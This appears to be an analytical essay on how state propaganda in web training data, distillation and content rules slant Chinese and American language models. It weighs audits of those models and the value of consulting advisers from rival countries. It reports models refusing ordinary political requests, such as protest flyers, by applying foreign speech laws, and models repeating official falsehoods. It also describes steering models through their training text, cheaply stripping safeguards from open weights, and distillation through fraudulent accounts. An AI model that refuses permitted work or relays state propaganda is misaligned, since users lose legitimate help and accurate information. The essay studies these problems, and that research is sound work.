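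| Documents added | What the comparison separates | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | the starting point | Yes |
| Random Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text | the effect of reading more Chinese | Yes |
| Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers | the effect of reading Chinese news | No, its system is a hybrid |
| Articles the government scripted | the effect of the scripts themselves | No, it is a democracy |

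The answers come from the end of the experiment, after each copy had trained on 64,000 documents. The researchers matched the two sets of newspaper articles by length, year and broad topic, so the sets differed mainly in whether the government had scripted the articles.

GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's, and picked whichever was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the new documents had no effect, each copy's answer would be picked about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, one copy had its answer picked in almost 80 per cent of the comparisons in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less than those about China.

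This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training text and observed the effect on the answers, so it provides the causal evidence. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative because it shows an effect beyond that of training on Chinese newspapers in general. The comparison is imperfect because, within broad topics such as "local politics", the scripted articles may cover more flattering events.

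The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. Some of the more favourable answers may also be mistakes. For example, when asked about local elections, the copy trained on ordinary web pages replied that they were fair and that China had a multi-party system.

The experiment also does not show how strongly state text affects GPT or Claude. Models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining. It had also seen so little Chinese before that the articles had little other Chinese text to compete with. The researchers got the same general result with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that does not remove either difference from commercial training.

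Training on the scripted articles, which use simplified characters, also affected answers in other scripts and languages. The effect was strong in traditional Chinese and in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in Korean and English. If commercial models behave the same way, a reader in Taipei may get answers influenced by mainland newspapers she might not choose to read.

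### From the experiment to commercial models

If state text has a similar effect on commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time on questions about other subjects. The second figure is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not more favourable in Chinese about everything.

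Language models judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8 per cent of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's more capable model had the larger gap. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no consistent pattern for Britain or the United States.

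These comparisons cannot separate government influence from ordinary patriotism. Chinese people might write more warmly about China than foreigners do even if no official told them to. The English web has a slant too, so the gap between the languages does not show which answer is closer to the truth.

The gap also appeared in answers to 952 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Party, most of them from logs of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from those logs, half were for text to use in a school essay or a task at work, and 30 per cent were for information or an opinion. This suggests that a model's slant can reach people who never consulted it, through a classmate's essay or a colleague's report.

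In the last study, the researchers looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. Turkmen text online, for instance, comes largely from Turkmenistan, where the government controls the press. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more its national language tended to produce more favourable answers than English did. In the countries with the freest press, the national language made little difference or produced slightly less favourable answers.

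This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some have less text online, for example. To test whether these countries' languages produce warmer answers about governments in general, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so the languages do not have that general effect. But some other difference between countries such as Turkmenistan and Norway could still explain the result.

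Together, the six studies provide good evidence that state text has influenced commercial models, but much weaker evidence of how large the influence is. State text is in a typical training collection, commercial models can complete its phrases, similar text changed a model's answers under controlled conditions, and the expected pattern appears in products that people use.

The same mechanism can spread accurate information. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers. Any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text may have this influence, particularly in a language with few other sources.

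Some of the researchers own shares in technology companies or have received research funding from them, and one took a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper. The findings do not flatter those companies, so they are unlikely to be a result of these interests.

### The same tests on newer models

The original audits used models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. On its companion website, *Model Audit* repeats the comparison between Chinese and English with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* finds that the relationship with press freedom also persists.

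The original study sent refusals to the judges, but the replication drops any question that the model refused in either language. Gemini refused 23.8 per cent of the questions in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent, so their scores leave out these questions, which may include some of the most sensitive.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages. Its Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer in about 59 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The gap was small because the English answers were already strongly favourable. They described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" and its courts as fundamentally fair. Comparing a model's answers in two languages does not reveal a bias that both share.

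*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players. Each combination of model and language, such as GPT-5.5 in English, gets a strength α, and the probability that combination i is judged more favourable than combination j is

P(i beats j) = αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so it would give a more favourable answer than an average model about 98 per cent of the time. In an earlier comparison by Waight and colleagues, R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of questions. Like the 80 per cent in the Llama experiment, these figures do not measure the size of the difference.

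### How far an American adviser is independent of Beijing

A government can thus influence a model it cannot regulate. The researchers think this influence has so far been mostly a side effect of propaganda written for human readers, but they worry that governments will now publish material in order to influence models.

If state text in their training data makes both GPT's and DeepSeek's Chinese-language answers about the Party more favourable, the models share a bias. A reader who uses GPT as a neutral baseline will miss that bias and can correct only for what DeepSeek's later training added.

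Asking GPT in English would probably reduce the remaining bias, since the Chinese text has less effect on its English answers. Readers of less common languages may find the bias harder to avoid. In the FineWeb collection, Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8 per cent of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. State-owned media are not always propaganda. In one of the two written forms of Norwegian, they supply 7.7 per cent of pages, all from editorially independent broadcasters.

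The mix of state media on the English-language web has also changed. Outlets whose governments control what they publish supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages in the collection in 2013 and 93 per cent by mid-2025. Much of the recent increase occurred because many of the independent outlets began to block the programs that collect pages for training. Controlled outlets mostly kept allowing these programs, which suits their purpose of spreading a message.

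All state media together still made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, a smaller share than in 2013. The 93 per cent figure also depends on a 2025 classification that counts American government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled, although they had been counted as independent for years. Under the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

### American text in Chinese models

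Chinese developers also train on the English-language web. The English part of FineWeb contains about 15.7 million pages of state media from the United States, more than from any other country, compared with 8.3 million from Russia and 2.4 million from China. So if government text influences models built in other countries, Voice of America may have some effect on DeepSeek.

Page counts cannot show how large that effect is. Waight and colleagues did not train a model on American government text to see whether its answers about Washington became more favorable, so there is much less evidence for influence in this direction. American government outlets also have more competition in English, from newspapers, universities and millions of private writers, than Chinese government outlets have in Chinese.

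That larger body of English writing probably matters more for moral questions than state media do. It would give Chinese and American models many of the same assumptions about divorce or children's welfare without anyone intending it, which is one explanation for the American lean in the value surveys.

### What American companies say about distillation

American companies claim that Chinese developers have also trained their models directly on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, which AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

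OpenAI first raised the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China. According to a Reuters report in The News, the memo alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been used to get round OpenAI's access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect the models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

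DeepSeek had addressed a similar charge before. Its researchers told reviewers for *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text by other AI systems. This would be a weaker, unplanned form of distillation, and it could happen at any company that trains on the recent web.

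Later that February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies wanted to extract Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

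American officials and analysts have since repeated the charge. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, named China in a memo about distillation campaigns, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In written testimony for a congressional hearing, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data, but that data need not have come from an American model. He also relied on reports from the companies making the accusation.

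These allegations come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and repeating them does not make them independent findings. The two companies know who used their services and can see patterns that outsiders can't, so their claims deserve weight. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, and would benefit if Washington restricted those companies. It is also easier to show that accounts were suspicious than to show what a particular Chinese model learned from the answers.

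Even if every allegation is true, distillation may not have given Chinese models American moral views. The companies' complaints are about capabilities such as reasoning. A student model trained on millions of solutions to programming problems might learn a lot about code and very little about euthanasia. But if the exchanges included Claude's answers to personal and ethical questions, the student model could have learned how Claude weighs such questions, including any mistakes it makes.

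Distillation from Claude may not be the main cause. Haslett and colleagues found the same American lean in models from several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, which Anthropic's February statement does not name. Those companies could have distilled another American model, but shared web text and similar training for harmlessness could explain the lean without distillation.

Distillation can also carry a Chinese company's choices into an American model. In January 2025 DeepSeek openly published several smaller models that it had made by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's outputs. The Llama versions were pretrained by an American company, but they are not an independent check on R1 because they were later trained on its outputs.

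### Whether later training removes a slant

Waight and colleagues' experiment included a modest test of whether a slant survives later training. After each batch of Chinese documents, they trained the model on about 6,700 ordinary instructions, nearly all in English, and the favourable answers about China remained. When they translated the instructions into Chinese, the slant shrank but did not disappear. Training a model to be generally helpful therefore does not necessarily remove political leanings it acquired in pretraining, particularly if the two stages use different languages.

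Training that targets the slant itself could still succeed, though the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without making a model worse. Refusals seem easier to change. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Nous Research has since done similar work on Qwen.

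Both companies would benefit from a favourable result. Perplexity offered its altered model to customers, and Nous Research can attract users by showing that the original Qwen is full of propaganda. Their claims therefore need independent checking.

Such a check would have to look beyond refusals, since a model that no longer refuses may recite the official position. It would also have to use more than one language. In the experiment with Llama, Chinese articles affected the model's answers in Chinese far more than its answers in English, so retraining in English might similarly leave much of a model's behaviour in Chinese unchanged. An American company that tested only in English could sell a model that still answered Chinese-speaking customers as it did before retraining.

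A developer could also remove the difference between languages that the audits rely on by translating every question into English before the model answers it. The model would still have learned from the same text, but people would no longer see the contradiction between the two answers that now warns them.

Developers can also remove government text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filtered Russian-language pages. They cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator to block Russian state sites, but they also filter by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights, so the remaining pages on these subjects show what the state permits rather than what Russians think.

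That argument is persuasive, but filtering cannot restore what Russians would have written if they had been free to. It also lets someone else choose what stays in the training data. A Latvian regulator has its own reasons for blocking Russian sites, and a model that learns about Russia mainly from other countries' writing may pick up their prejudices. If Russian state text is copied onto other sites, as Chinese state text is, a list of blocked sites would miss most of it.

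Government text can also reach a model after training. Many models now search the web before they answer, and Li and colleagues found that when a search about a territorial dispute returned one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for state media in English, which governments write for foreigners. A model could therefore repeat an official position it found in a search, even if its developers had carefully cleaned its training data.

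### Shared, opposed and removable causes

Some of these causes push Chinese and American models in the same direction, so comparing the models hides the effect. Others make the models differ. Whether anyone can remove a cause depends on when in the model's development it arose.

| Cause | Effect on a comparison of Chinese and American models | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| English-heavy web text | shared, so the comparison hides it | developers, by collecting different text and training again |
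| Government text on the Chinese-language web | partly shared, so the comparison reveals only the difference in its effects | developers, by filtering before training, although copies are hard to find |
| Distillation from American models, where it happened | shared, if the student copies the teacher's views | the student's developer |
| Training to satisfy Chinese content rules | opposed on subjects that matter to Beijing | anyone who can retrain the public weights, at least in part |
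| Filters and system prompts | usually opposed on the same subjects | users who run the model elsewhere |
| State media in search results | shared if both models find the same pages | users, by choosing the sources |

The easiest influences to remove are mostly those that make Chinese and Western models disagree. A user can bypass a filter in an afternoon, and a small company can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen Square. Replacing the web text both kinds of model learned from would require training a new model from scratch, and nobody has a large supply of writing free of the same assumptions.

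Retraining a Chinese model to be more candid therefore has a mixed effect on its value as a second adviser. It becomes a better source on Chinese politics because it no longer withholds information it learned in training. But it may also become more like the American models, especially if an American company chooses the new answers, and the retraining does not remove the errors that all of the models learned from the same web pages.

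## Whether rival jurisdictions protect reflection

Even if Chinese and American models share many errors, people might be safer with both than with models from one country alone. The argument for jurisdictional diversity, which means having advisers made under different governments and legal systems, has five premises:

1. No single government controls every adviser.
2. Advisers from rival states differ on the subjects that governments are most likely to steer.
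3. Each adviser therefore exposes what the other hides.
4. People can consult both.
5. People can weigh the conflicting answers well.

If all five are true, a government that steers its own country's advisers can't stop people from learning what those advisers leave out. But all five must be true for the same person and the same subject. A reader in Shanghai may not be able to consult the same sources as a reader in Nairobi, and for either of them the argument may hold on questions about Taiwan but fail on questions about divorce.

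### No government controls every adviser

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can retrain models made in the other country, so neither can impose the same falsehood on both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. This would give a society in a long reflection some protection. If one regime took over its country's AI advisers and taught them to present its rule as the natural end of moral progress, people elsewhere could still reason with advisers it had not altered.

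The value of the insurance depends on how likely both governments are to fail together. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of taking full control of its country's advisers in the next fifty years. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a war or a frightening accident could lead both governments to take control at once. If such a shared cause accounts for about half of each government's 10 per cent risk, the chance that both take control rises to a little over 5 per cent.

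The protection that rival jurisdictions offer is also uneven, because Beijing already has legal power over what public chatbots in China produce. If an American government seized control of its country's models, Chinese models would probably still describe that government's abuses in detail, but they might be less helpful to someone who wanted to know why any government should tolerate its critics.

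A government can also influence an adviser it doesn't control. Waight and colleagues found that text from the Chinese state reaches American models through the web. Osmonbekov describes another route, which Meta's Oversight Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". The board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models came from DeepSeek and five American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent about freer ones.

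Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about the king of Thailand, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting a monarch. The companies had apparently trained these models to be cautious in a way that applied Thai legal restrictions to a user in Australia.

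Two American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, so someone Claude turned away could have got her flyer from another American company. The premise about control is true, but in this case competition within one country provided the protection that rivalry between countries is supposed to provide.

### Subjects on which rival states agree

Governments have the most reason to steer advisers on subjects that affect their own power and reputation, and rival governments usually want different things said about those subjects. The audits show this pattern for Xinjiang, Taiwan and the Communist Party.

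However, rival states also share interests. Every government wants people to obey its laws, and most want their surveillance to look necessary and their secrets to stay secret. Two advisers steered by rival governments could disagree about which country is free while agreeing that protesters should go home. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models from the two countries already name authoritarian role models at similar rates.

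Rivalry still offers a partial remedy, because each government tends to condemn the other for things it excuses in itself. A reader can ask an American model what is wrong with Chinese surveillance and a Chinese model what is wrong with American surveillance. If the first answer is that the police can read messages without a judge's permission, and the second is that companies sell people's locations to the state, she can apply both objections to her own government. She has to do this herself, since the answers may not state the general principle. The method fails where both states do something that neither criticises.

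Companies in rival countries, however, may steer their models in the same way. Both may soften their models' advice on religion or sex because they fear customer complaints, and national rivalry gives neither a motive to behave differently.

### What a rival exposes

Governments, companies and journalists, rather than the models, have the motive to expose a rival. American officials publish tests of how often Chinese models repeat Beijing's talking points. American products also face scrutiny. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that a developer found code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool. Anthropic replied that it had added the code to combat distillation and would remove it.

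Rivalry probably made both sides investigate more thoroughly in these cases. But this doesn't help a person who asks a model about her pension unless somebody has studied how models answer such questions, and rival governments have little reason to pay for that research.

A second adviser also can't expose the first if its makers built it from the first. Colville and colleagues tested a model that Abeja, a Japanese company with backing from Google and Nvidia and 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry, had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model answered in Chinese, and in one reply it described itself as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". A Japanese reader who consulted both Abeja's model and Qwen would have thought she had two opinions. She might not have learned that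 one was built on the other, because many Chinese developers' licences don't require anyone who builds on their models to name them.

Not every descendant behaves like this. Semafor reports that CTGT, an American company, trained a small model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to test whether the censorship would pass to the new model through "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait from outputs that do not mention that trait. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and had models from four American laboratories judge the answers. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them. The student replied that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

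The two findings are compatible. Abeja adapted weights that already contained Qwen's training on China, whereas CTGT used examples to transfer skills, mainly in finance. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. It also sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese models. Still, its result is a reason to test each derived model for a slant instead of assuming it inherited one.

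### Who can consult both

People in China are the least able to consult both Chinese and Western models. According to *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, Beijing blocks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other Western AI service. The Interim Measures would not cover someone in China who privately ran an American open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, because she would not be offering a public service. But few people have the equipment or skill to do this.

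Most foreign restrictions on DeepSeek are narrower. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), which reprints a Reuters list, includes these:

| Country | What the authorities did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Australia | banned DeepSeek from government devices |
| Czech Republic | banned public bodies from using DeepSeek's services |
| Germany | asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores |
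| Italy | blocked the app over its use of personal data |
| Netherlands | banned civil servants from using the app |
| South Korea | suspended new downloads from February until late April |
| Taiwan | banned government departments from using the service |

Nearly all of these governments cited security or the handling of personal data. Taiwan also raised concerns about censorship. India's finance ministry asked its employees to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work. Concerns about data are a reason to avoid DeepSeek's servers, but not to avoid a locally run copy of its model.

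The American order goes further. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued it on 24 July 2026, mainly because of the risk that federal employees' data would reach the Chinese authorities. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools based on them. That would seem to include retrained versions such as Perplexity's R1 1776, even when they run on an American server. The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

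The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China want to go further and ban Chinese models from all federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November, the two committees published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

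A general ban would be harder. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that it could violate the First Amendment, since the models are freely available online. The Trump administration has instead discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using them. Disclosure would also help deliberators, who need to know whether two AI advisers derive from the same model, but only if American companies also had to name the American models behind their products.

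Beijing may also restrict foreign access to Chinese models. In the summer, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign use of their best models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). On 16 October, the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export controls. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters that were trained on "important data", and models ranked among the world's top ten on certain measures. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences.

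The draft was open for public comment for a month, so its terms could change, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In November, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*.

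The draft would not restrict foreigners who use a model through its maker's API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That exception keeps Chinese models available, but in the form that gives their makers the most control. Foreigners could still query a model, with whatever filters and system prompt the company had added. They might lose access to downloadable copies, which outsiders can examine, retrain and keep using if relations between their country and China worsen.

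The US government has already shown that access to a model can end suddenly. In 2026 it briefly barred people outside the United States from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the ban at the start of July. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reports that the European Commission then promised "contingency measures" in case a provider or a foreign government cuts off a model again.

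Most private individuals outside China can still consult both kinds of model, and many already use Chinese ones without knowing it. Colville and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the modified models published on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen. In October 2026, the three most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace were Chinese. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

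These figures show that Chinese models are widespread, but not that people consult them for a second opinion. A traveller who asks Airbnb's agent for a refund, for example, is not using it to compare political views. If cheap Chinese models replaced American ones in most products, people might have less variety than before.

### Weighing two slanted advisers

Suppose government A has tried a policy that, with no other information, is equally likely to have succeeded or failed. A's adviser praises the policy 95 per cent of the time if it succeeded and 80 per cent of the time if it failed. The adviser from rival B is equally slanted the other way, so it condemns the policy 95 per cent of the time if it failed and 80 per cent of the time if it succeeded. Once the outcome is fixed, their answers are independent. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate from their answers the probability that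 the policy succeeded.

| A's adviser | B's adviser | How often, if it succeeded | How often, if it failed | Probability that it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praises | condemns | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| praises | praises | 19% | 4% | 83% |
| condemns | condemns | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| condemns | praises | 1% | 1% | 50% |

In about three cases out of four, each adviser takes its usual side and their verdicts cancel out. The reader learns something from them only when one adviser departs from its usual side and agrees with the other.

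If a reader had to guess, hearing the second verdict would not make her right more often. A reader who always believes A's adviser is right 57.5 per cent of the time, because she is right about 95 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures. A reader who consults both advisers, follows them when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't is also right 57.5 per cent of the time. Unlike the first reader, though, she knows which of her guesses deserve confidence. She can treat the 23 per cent of cases in which the advisers agree as fairly settled and spend her time investigating the rest. To do better on the disputed cases, she needs the advisers' evidence and arguments.

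She also has to know how slanted each adviser is. A cynic who ignores both learns nothing from the cases where they agree. Someone who gives both sides equal weight in every dispute will remain undecided even when one side has documents and the other has only slogans.

Labeling a model with its country of origin only partly solves this problem. The label indicates the likely direction of a slant on Taiwan, but not its size, and it doesn't help a reader judge answers about chemistry. A reader who discounts all of a Chinese model's output would reject true statements along with false ones. She may also assume that an American model without a label is neutral.

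Audits of models can't show whether people actually behave like the careful reader. An experiment could give some participants one American model, others two American models, and others an American and a Chinese one. The group with two American models is essential because any second opinion might help. Some participants would see the models' origins, some would also read a warning about bias, and others would see neither. Researchers would then compare participants' accuracy on questions with known answers, their confidence, and how many of the relevant arguments they could state on questions without known answers. They would also need participants who strongly favour one of the two countries, since those people are the most likely to reject the rival country's model.

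Attitudes to Chinese models give only indirect evidence. In a survey that Colville and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of 292 European AI users were willing to use Chinese models. But the respondents included companies and developers, who may have been considering price and performance. Willingness to use Qwen for sorting invoices doesn't imply trust in its answers about Tibet.

### How rivalry changes the advisers

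Rivalry between governments can change the models' slants, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. A government that thinks foreign models spread foreign ideas has a reason to make its own country's models promote opposing ones. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a Chinese directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and warns that a company that adopts a Chinese model also takes in its developers' priorities and assumptions. If officials on both sides reason this way, they may come to see a candid model as a missed chance to spread their own country's views.

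Competition for customers works in the opposite direction. Moonshot hopes to earn much of its revenue abroad, where a chatbot that recites slogans may put off subscribers. This may be why some answers on its international website were more balanced than the downloadable model's, although the website's access to foreign sources could also explain the difference. Such a company also has an incentive to make its steering less obvious rather than stop.

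Rivalry also gives governments reasons to restrict access. A foreign adviser is more useful to a reader when it contradicts the official account, but it may also look more dangerous to officials. The conditions that make two advisers disagree are therefore likely to make it harder to consult both. This is the argument's most serious weakness, because the second premise tends to undermine the fourth.

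### National models and other sources of variety

Some people outside China and the United States find a choice between the two too narrow. Shortly after Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Jürgen Seitz, a professor of AI for digital media, argued in the German magazine *Focus+* that Europe should run Chinese open-weight models on European servers until it has good models of its own. Lingua Sinica notes that Chinese state media welcomed the article as evidence of "another development path" for Europe. Their approval doesn't make Seitz wrong, but his case is mainly about dependence, and a model may still give steered answers even if Washington can't switch it off.

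Others want models that know more about their own societies. Singapore's digital minister has argued that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of the country or its neighbours. The head of a Nigerian company that builds on DeepSeek told Bloomberg that Chinese open models are cheap and flexible and help keep data under local control. A Malaysian company, Zetrix, presents its NurAI model as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models. NurAI draws on Islamic scholars from across Southeast Asia and aims to follow Islamic law.

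Of these, NurAI comes closest to offering a different moral outlook. A reader could examine how it reasons from a religious text to a conclusion about debt or divorce. But Zetrix built it on DeepSeek's V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff, and Colville and colleagues found that asking sensitive questions in Chinese or with typing errors could make it revert to DeepSeek's training. NurAI may therefore be a real alternative on divorce but not on Xinjiang.

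Colville and colleagues are more worried about what governments will do with national models. They cite local versions of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored material on human rights or promoted narrow definitions of those rights. One Indian version of DeepSeek, which kept some of the original model's political biases, also refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi or to criticise his government, according to Lingua Sinica.

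National models protect reflection only where people can also use foreign ones and where local companies, universities or religious groups can publish rivals to the official model. Even in a world with fifty national models, a citizen whose government promotes one and blocks the rest would see no variety.

Differences between companies in one country may matter as much as differences between countries. In the Oversight Board's tests, a user refused by one American company's model could get an answer from another's. Ozerov found that some Chinese models discuss their government's human rights record while others defend it. On most of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, GPT-4.1 was closer to Qwen, a Chinese model, than to Llama, another American one. A country's laws limit how far its companies can differ on protected subjects, so a user who wants a different answer about Tiananmen Square would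 do better with a foreign company's model than with a second Chinese one. On most other subjects, a company's nationality only roughly predicts its choices.

Open weights allow more people to make such choices. A group of disabled people could retrain a model on their own writing about medical care and publish the result. The new model might reflect considerations that no large company had thought to include, though it would keep most of what the original had learned. Open weights also let people remove protections. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Some of those safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks rather than from criticizing the Party.

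### A citizens' panel

Suppose a European parliament asks 40 citizens, chosen by lot, whether the government should be able to block websites during riots. The organisers give the panel an American model and a Chinese one. No single government controls both models, and the organisers can legally provide them. They run the Chinese model from downloaded weights on their own server, which avoids its maker's filters and keeps the panel's questions out of China.

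The panel begins by asking each model how China and the United States control the internet. As the audits would suggest, the Chinese model describes American pressure on social media companies at length and the Great Firewall only briefly, while the American model does roughly the reverse. Together, the two answers give the members a longer list of ways a government can abuse its control over the internet than either would alone, and the members can check each item against court records and news reports.

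The members then ask about their own country. Neither model's maker has an obvious stake in the answer, so the members can no longer expect rivalry to make one model mention what the other omits. Both models may assume that officials can quickly tell a dangerous website from a harmless one. The organisers therefore ask each model for the strongest case on each side, remove the models' names, and invite a police commander, a journalist and a civil liberties lawyer to say what is missing. Half of the members see the names only after they have written down which arguments they find convincing. If seeing the names changes their minds, they have to explain why.

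Later, the parliament asks the same panel whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of a patient who requests it. The members can use the same two models, but neither Beijing nor Washington has much to gain from how they answer. China's content rules don't prescribe a position on euthanasia, and the value surveys suggest that both models will lean in a similar direction.

The panel's models might still disagree, as the older models that Negru and colleagues tested did about assisted dying. If they do, the members should read the reasons closely, but they have no grounds to assume that the models will expose each other's omissions as rivals would. If the models agree, that is weak evidence, because both may have learned from the same articles and had the same training in how to sound compassionate.

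The panel would do better to look for people and records that the models' training data may represent poorly. It could ask for data from countries where euthanasia is legal, and hear from disabled people who fear pressure to choose death. A model like NurAI might explain how an Islamic scholar would approach the question, although the panel could also invite a scholar. A nurse who has cared for patients who asked to die, some of whom changed their minds, is more likely than a second general-purpose model to raise something the first model missed.
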